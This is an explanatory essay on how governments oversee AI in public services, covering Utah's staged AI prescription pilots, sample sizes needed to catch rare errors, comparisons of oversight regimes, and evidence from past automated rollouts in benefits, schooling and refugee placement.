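Utah had already tried staged oversight with Doctronic, a company whose AI has renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions since January 2026. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a doctor had to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone. Doctors would then review a random 10% of renewals.

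Doctronic's data from before the launch showed its AI matching doctors in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). In the first five months of the pilot, doctors agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, the sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, but the eight-point gap is still a good reason not to rely on a supplier's own figure. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations. A similar drop would take that figure to about 88 per cent, well short of the 95 per cent Nolla needs.

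The refill pilot also caused a dispute about who should have been consulted. On 20 April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board sent a letter strongly recommending its suspension, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and the state replied the next day, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The pilot continued, and the state began an independent review. The AI office involved board members before the acne pilot, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

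### How many prescriptions a doctor must check

Staged oversight assumes that the early checks will reveal the serious errors. Whether they do depends on how rare the errors are. If the AI makes a certain error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* checked cases contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, doctors must therefore check

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

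cases, which is roughly 3 ÷ *p*. The table assumes one prescription per patient and a doctor who always recognises the error.

| How often the error occurs | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it | Chance of seeing it in the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 39 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 per cent |

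The first two stages will therefore reveal common mistakes but probably not rare ones. Suppose that once in 1,000 prescriptions the AI gives a pregnant patient a cream that is unsafe in pregnancy. To have a 95% chance of seeing this error at least once, doctors would need to check 2,995 prescriptions, so after 500 checks they would still need another 2,495. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 100 of them, the remaining checks would take 25 months, more than twice the length of the whole pilot. By then the AI would have issued 25,000 more prescriptions, about 25 of them with the error.

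Choosing cases well helps more than enlarging the random sample. If all these errors occur among the 5 per cent of patients who give a particular answer in the questionnaire, doctors could check all 50 of those patients' prescriptions each month and find about one error with half the work. A random sample is still necessary, because nobody can list in advance every kind of patient for whom the AI might fail.

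The rule about adverse events has the same limit. If none of 500 patients has a serious one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Nolla's doctors will also review every reported side effect, but this would miss a patient whose rash wasn't acne and who stopped using the app without reporting a problem.

The test of agreement is better suited to small numbers. If doctors truly agree with an AI 91 per cent of the time, it has about a one in ten chance of reaching 95 agreements out of the first 100, and almost no chance of reaching 475 out of 500. However, a doctor who sees the AI's choice before giving an opinion may be inclined to accept it. The test would be stricter if one of the two doctors in the first stage prescribed without seeing that choice.

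Cases from small groups of patients need to be counted separately. The app judges photographs of faces, and exam software has already detected darker faces less reliably than lighter ones. If 50 of the first 500 patients have darker skin and the AI makes a serious error with one in 50 such patients, there is a 36 per cent chance that it will make no serious errors among those 50. Utah could keep checking every case in such a group until it had checked enough, even after the other patients had moved to stage 3.

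### The four regimes compared

| | EU, Article 46 | US federal waiver | Canada's directive | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exceptional threat to security, health, the environment or key assets | A requirement would add risk or obstruct critical work | Launch of an automated decision system | A company applies to test a product that ordinary rules don't allow |
| Who decides | National regulator | The agency's own chief AI officer | The department, with higher approval for riskier systems | The state AI office and the licensing division |
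| Exit date | When the assessment ends | None fixed | None, but regular reassessment | 5 October 2027 |
| Evidence to collect | The postponed conformity assessment | A written justification | Impact assessment, then monitoring | Agreement with doctors, side effects, monthly reports |
| Fallback | None specified | Depends on what the agency waives | A backup at the two highest levels | A doctor, by message |
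| Appeal | Complaint to the regulator | Required, unless waived | Department must explain how to challenge a decision | Legal claims for harm remain open |
| Publication | Notice to the Commission and member states | Waiver and justification made public | Impact assessment made public | Agreement made public |

Utah's pilot has the firmest exit date and the clearest conditions for each step. M-25-21 has the strictest requirements for telling the public why an agency skipped a check, and Canada's directive is the clearest about what must be ready before launch. A public body could combine these features.

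None of the four requires a comparison group. Utah's monthly reports cover the number of patients and any outcomes the company observes, so the state may learn that most patients' skin improved, but not whether it improved more than it would have otherwise. The company could find out at little expense because the first stage is limited to 100 patients. If 300 people sign up, it could draw lots for the 100 places, as the charity in Botswana did for its phone calls, and then photograph all 300 people's skin again before the rest join.

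### Do the checks delay help?

The case against waiting is that it also harms people. Doctronic argues that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't see a doctor for three weeks may skip doses and risk a stroke, according to Medical Economics (2026). Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says AI can help people who would otherwise face long waits or go without care. About one in three Americans live in a "health-care desert", according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, mentions long waits, high prices and staff shortages. If the alternative is no treatment, an AI that is right nine times out of ten could be a large improvement, and every month of extra testing also causes harm that nobody counts.

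This argument is strong against a rule that keeps a system out of use until the evidence is complete, but much weaker against staged oversight. Utah's patients could get prescriptions from the first day, because the stages only limited how many people could join at first and how far the AI could act alone.

Checking every prescription also takes fairly little time at a small scale. If a review takes five minutes, two doctors checking 100 prescriptions each need about 17 hours between them. Checking 1,000 prescriptions a month takes about 83 hours, or half of one doctor's time. Full review becomes a serious obstacle only when the service grows. At 20,000 prescriptions a month, it would occupy about ten doctors, which is a good reason to check only samples, but by then the company would have thousands of checked cases to justify the change.

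Fast access also does not reach everyone who lacks a doctor. Patients must go online and photograph their old labels to use the refill service, so it may exclude people who don't use such technology, according to Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026). Doctronic offers a free video consultation to patients whose renewal its AI turns down, which is a useful fallback for those who were able to apply online.

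The best place to save time depends on who is harmed by a mistake. Wisconsin could let its model approve unemployment claims at once because the state paid for wrong approvals. In medicine a wrong approval can injure the patient, so a doctor should check approvals first. A refusal can also hurt a patient who then goes without a drug they need, so it should go straight to a person. It is sensible to loosen these checks early for acne creams, because most mistakes with them do little lasting harm, but not for heart drugs, where 250 checked renewals would show only that an error is probably rarer than about 1 in 80.

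## What the cases share and where they differ

Utah's acne pilot has an end date, lets patients refuse, and has doctors check for errors before the first prescriptions go out. Almost none of the 2020 rollouts had all three. The table applies the six questions from the opening section to every case.

| Case | What it replaced | What people knew beforehand | Whom it served worst | Who could refuse | How errors came to light | What stayed |
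|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote lessons | Ordinary classes | Much about planned online courses, little about sudden switches | Pupils who were poor or offline | Almost no one | Researchers compared test scores | Laptops, platforms and accounts |
| Phone tutoring | Nothing, or radio lessons | A tested way of teaching | Families without a phone | Any family | Comparison groups | A plan to reach a million pupils in Karnataka |
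| Learning apps | Classwork | Nothing about privacy, though tests were free | Children whose data reached advertisers | Only pupils who gave up lessons | A campaign group's audit | Edmodo closed its American service |
| Exam-monitoring software | Exam halls | Little independent testing | Students with darker skin | Few, at the risk of losing credit | Students, researchers and a lawsuit | Some use at 32 of 119 British universities |
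| England's 2020 grades | Exams | Accuracy if teachers ranked pupils perfectly | Strong pupils at schools with weak results | No one | Protests after results day | Nothing |
| Oak's lessons | Classes, later lesson planning | Very little | Pupils who were offline | Any school | Surveys, a review and one trial | A public body |
| Epic's risk score | Nothing (it added to nurses' judgement) | No outside test on COVID-19 patients | Patients who got worse despite a low score | Staff could ignore it | A later study at one hospital | Predictive models in most hospitals |
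| RECOVERY drug trial | Guesswork about treatments | Conflicting evidence | Patients who drew a useless drug | Any patient | Comparison group | The drugs that worked |
| Fraud checks in Michigan and California | Checks by staff | Not how many flags were false | Honest claimants who missed a message | No one | Lawsuits, and claimants proving who they were | Years of litigation in Michigan |
| Wisconsin's approval model | Part of a long queue | Its scores on past decisions | Claimants it left in the queue | No one, but it could only approve | State auditors | At least seven months' use |
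| Unemployment chatbots | Calls to staff | Suppliers' own figures | People with difficult questions | Anyone who could get through by phone | Researchers' test questions | Chatbots in 25 states |
| Nebraska's Medicaid checks | No earlier work test | Arkansas's failed attempt | People who missed a letter | No one | Early state figures and press reports | A legal duty |
| Utah's acne pilot | A doctor's visit, or no treatment | The company's own agreement rate | People who don't use apps | Any patient | Doctors' checks | Ends in October 2027 |

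Officials often had warnings they did not use. California had the example of Michigan's false accusations when it stopped payments years later, and Nebraska had Arkansas's example. American schools had a warning too. Before the pandemic, pupils at full-time online charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, were a year behind in maths and nearly half a year behind in reading, according to Smithsonian magazine's *What the Covid-19 Pandemic Revealed About Remote School*.

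### Who could complain

In most of these cases, the people the system served worst were also in a poor position to object. In São Paulo, the missing pupils had stopped answering, and in California, fewer than one in twenty of the people the state disqualified had the decision overturned on appeal.

Missouri is a purer example because no algorithm was at fault. Applicants for food aid must complete an interview, which usually means getting through to a call centre. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) report in *Due Process on Hold* that up to half of the state's refusals were procedural, for reasons such as a missed interview. Some applicants called ten to twenty times without success. It took a lawsuit to establish that the congestion violated their right to a fair procedure. The same congestion also makes it hard for applicants to complain.

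England's exam grades are an exception. The pupils who lost most were at schools with weak results, but the government gave way in four days because those affected found out quickly and together. The pupils all learned their grades on the same morning, knew others in the same position, and had the support of teachers and newspapers. California stopped 1.1 million claims, about four times the number of grades England had lowered, but the claimants did not know each other and the state had not told them in advance.

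Evidence also matters once a complaint reaches a court or an inquiry. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies benefits cases by how much of the evidence came out. All of it came out in Australia's Robodebt case, which ended in a Royal Commission, and in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, which brought down a government. A challenge to Indiana's welfare automation failed without such disclosure. Successful cases may also force more evidence into the open. However, California reversed its lockouts without disclosing its evidence.

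### What the routine figures left out

São Paulo reported no dropouts, and California's weekly count of ineligible claimants left out 3.4 million people. More recently, the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays American pensions and disability benefits, reported an average "speed of answer" of 13.3 minutes for June 2025, but callers who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

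Callbacks probably explain most of the difference. According to AARP, about three quarters of callers wait for a callback, and the headline figure leaves that time out. If a quarter of callers hold for 64.5 minutes and the rest are counted as waiting almost no time, the average is about 16 minutes, close to the headline figure. Fox News reports that the figure also excluded about 25 million calls that ended without service in the 2025 fiscal year.

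The Social Security Administration's backlog of disability claims fell from 1.27 million to 830,000 in 20 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). In an overlapping period, the number of appeals waiting for a hearing rose by more than 73,000, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*. The fall is six times as large as the rise, so most of the improvement is probably real, but applicants who are refused quickly and wrongly still have to appeal and wait in a slower queue.

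RECOVERY avoided this problem by using national records to count deaths among everyone who joined, so losing track of people could not make its results look better.

### Free products and quick tests

Nobody had to justify choosing most learning apps, São Paulo's donated platform or Epic's risk score, because they cost nothing extra. The pattern continues with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) evaluated the paid version, but in April 2025 it gave all staff the free version, which the evaluation did not cover (DWP, 2026). A high price did not guarantee scrutiny either, as Michigan's $47 million fraud-detection system shows.

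Many tools outlasted the emergency, though often with fewer users. Teachers used Oak's AI assistant less as its trial went on. Use of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers also tended to fall during a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Where tools ended abruptly, as with England's grading model and hydroxychloroquine, an official had the power to stop them and a result made continuing hard to defend.

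Fast testing was possible where somebody had prepared for it, but preparation was not always enough. Sierra Leone's phone trial was well prepared but still finished after schools reopened. In Switzerland, a trial of an AI tool that suggests where refugees should live began in January 2020, but the results came out in September 2026 because the main outcome was employment over three years. An office can prepare staff, data and a lottery in advance, but if the outcome takes years to appear, it has to pick an earlier sign, such as whether a claimant gets a correct decision within a month.

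Jeremy Roschelle of the non-profit Digital Promise told Undark that schools were using so many products that it was almost impossible to find a control group. That is true if the control group must use no technology, but the trial of Oak's assistant avoided the problem by letting both groups use other AI tools.

### Where schools are a poor guide to AI

School closures removed the ordinary service, but many AI rollouts leave it in place. A benefits office can compare the new system with its own staff, so "better than nothing" is too low a standard. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* how much the choice of comparison matters. They tested an AI tool that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits in Colorado. Eight staff worked on 200 old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and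 reviewers judged the questions without knowing who had written them.

The reviewers compared the AI's unedited questions with those the office had sent, and preferred the AI's in 54 per cent of comparisons and the office's in 31 per cent. But staff wrote equally good questions with and without the tool, which saved them an average of four seconds a draft. All eight still called it useful. The staff in the trial may have been unusually good, and they had no backlog to clear, so the tool might help more in a crisis, though nobody has tested that.

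Officials did not cause the pandemic, but they do create some of the pressures now used to justify rushing AI into public services. *Social Security Has Slashed 14% of Its Workforce Since Early 2025* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that SSA has cut 8,000 jobs, 14 per cent of its workforce, since January 2025, and that half were in customer-facing roles. A government that needs software to cope with its own cuts could instead rehire staff or move the deadline. The manager of a local office usually can't do either, so urgency is a better excuse for the manager than for the government.

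AI models also change much more after purchase than remote lessons did. Colorado's tool used a small open model that could run on the state's own servers but was far less capable than today's best models. A disappointing trial may therefore be out of date within a year, and an encouraging one may be too if the supplier updates the model or the office's cases change.

Closures also produced thousands of separate experiments, because each school taught remotely in its own way, whereas one AI model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 20 offices each handle 50 claims from seasonal workers, and each office has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the rule for them and getting all 50 wrong. On average 100 of the 1,000 claims go wrong, and there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one office makes the mistake. An auditor could spot the mistake because that office's results would differ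 from those of other offices. If all 20 offices use a single model with the same 10 per cent chance of misreading the rule, the average is still 100, but there is a 90 per cent chance that no claims go wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 do. In that second case, the auditor has no office with different results to compare. The advantage of a single model is that one correction fixes every office, and claimants no longer depend on which caseworker they get.

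Finally, a wrong AI decision can be easier to reverse than lost schooling, but only if somebody notices the mistake soon. A pupil can't repeat a lost year at the same age, while England replaced its grades within days. Michigan's claimants, however, waited until 2024 for a settlement over accusations that began in 2013, and by then repayment could not undo the harm of years without the money.

### What waiting costs

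About 30,000 people died in fiscal 2023 while waiting for a disability decision from the Social Security Administration, Nextgov/FCW reported in 2024. Between 2014 and 2019, 50,000 people went bankrupt while waiting for their appeals, according to CBS News. These figures don't show what the delays caused, because many applicants were old or seriously ill and some would have died anyway.

Other studies come closer to isolating the effect of delay. One followed American veterans who had visited an emergency department with a mental health condition. Waiting an extra 11.7 days for the next appointment raised deaths over the following two years by about 1.5 per cent, according to Healthcare Economist's *Impact of mental health wait times on mortality* (2025). If 40 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that is fewer than one extra death per 1,000, but it could add up to many deaths across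 a national health service.

Rotterdam assigns welfare applications to caseworkers largely by chance, and some caseworkers are slower than others. Vethaak, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025), in *Deter and Deteriorate*, used this to measure the effect of an extra week of processing. Among people who eventually received benefits, it added 0.44 weeks on welfare and took away 0.36 weeks of work over the next two years. This happened even though the city backdates payments to the day of application. If a tool shortened the wait by two weeks for 10,000 such people, the estimate implies about 7,200 more weeks of work in total. Some other applicants, mostly those with better job prospects, gave up their claims when processing took longer, so the average effect on all applicants was close to zero.

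### What AI has added in public offices

The refugee trial is the best evidence that AI can improve a public decision. Swiss placement officers must send each refugee family to one of 26 cantons. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how a computer randomly split 2,000 cases into two groups. Officers saw a canton the AI had chosen to maximise employment for one group, and a canton picked at random under the same quotas for the other. They did not know which kind of suggestion they were seeing, and they accepted 97 per cent of the suggestions.

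Refugees in the AI group worked in 24.5 per cent of months over three years, compared with 22.3 per cent in the other group. After three years, the share of cases with an adult in work was 5.2 percentage points higher than the other group's 47.7 per cent. The researchers estimated that the tool cost 50 Swiss francs per adult to run and saved the state about 1,300 net, excluding the cost of building it. They had developed the method themselves, and the range of plausible values for the main effect starts barely above zero. Still, the trial is strong evidence, because officers and refugees did not know the tool was in use and so could not have skewed the results in its favour.

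A chatbot has also helped caseworkers, under more artificial conditions. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits 45 hard questions about food-aid rules. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right, while those shown suggestions got 76 per cent right when at least 96 per cent of the suggestions were correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves so that they could control how many were correct.

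In one study of caseworkers, a single wrong suggestion on an easy question cut the share of correct answers by two thirds. On hard questions, caseworkers scored only 65 per cent even when every suggestion they saw was right. A real chatbot for these workers got 76 to 82 per cent of the same test questions right. The study tested multiple-choice answers, not conversations with clients. Its design should remain useful as models change, because it measured what people do with advice of a given quality, whichever model produces it.

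The evidence on general office assistants is weaker. DWP found that Copilot users saved 19 minutes a day compared with non-users, but the users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, and they estimated the savings themselves. No front-line staff took part. The Department for Business and Trade found small time savings but no evidence of higher productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot*. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports that processing times fell by 18 per cent in one Brazilian office and 50 per cent in another after staff took a course on using free chatbots. Gomes managed both offices and taught the course, and the study had no comparison office.

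### Why haste can still be a mistake

A model learns from past data, which is less useful in an emergency. The Swiss tool made no detectable difference for refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, whose first years fell in the pandemic, but it raised the share of months worked by 3.9 percentage points for those placed in 2022 and 2023. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they had warned before seeing any results that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. They retrained the model roughly every quarter, but that was not enough. A government that bought the tool in March 2020 to cope with the pandemic would have gained little from it during the crisis.

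The successful tools also took a lot of preparation. The Swiss team had tested its method on past placements, agreed quotas with the government and left the final decision to officers. The trial's results are therefore only weak evidence that AI introduced in a hurry would work.

The queue may also have a cause that AI does not address. In Missouri, callers abandoned 32 per cent of the calls that reached the interview queue. If everyone who hung up called again until they got through, 1,000 interviews would take about 1,470 calls. The usual staffing formula leaves out these repeat calls, so it underestimates the staff needed. Daw and colleagues calculate that Missouri could achieve the effect of a large hiring drive with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or asked people to renew their benefits less often.

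AI may also be least useful where staff most want help. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a Canadian child-welfare agency and found that language models could track routine progress in case notes but missed cases that called for a social worker's judgement, where staff wanted support.

### Facts that should decide

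Much of the decision depends on how long people wait now and how long a mistake takes to fix. Suppose a new system saves each claimant *s* weeks, but wrongly refuses an extra share *e* of them, who each need *r* weeks to get the refusal reversed. If the office launches before testing, claimants gain on average only if

*e* < *s* ÷ *r*

If the system saves two weeks and a refusal takes 20 weeks to reverse, the office can accept extra wrong refusals for up to 10 per cent of applicants. If reversal takes 200 weeks, the limit is 1 per cent. The length of the test does not change these limits, because a longer test proportionally increases both the number of people who miss the time saved and the number who avoid a wrong refusal.

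An office can't know *e* before it tests the system, but it usually has a good idea of *s* and *r*. The real limit is lower than the formula gives, because the formula counts every week without income as equally bad, and the tenth is worse than the first.

By this measure Wisconsin was right to move fast, because its model could not refuse anyone. California's mass stop saved legitimate claimants no time, so only the fraud it prevented could justify it. The Swiss tool was low-risk because the alternative was a random choice.

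Before rushing to use new software, an office should also find out whether it can make the wait less harmful to applicants. Rotterdam's caseworkers can pay applicants 90 per cent of their expected benefit from the fifth week, and Vethaak and colleagues found that these advances increased later employment and earnings. An office that can do the same has more time to test its software. It will sometimes pay people who turn out to be ineligible and may not get that money back.
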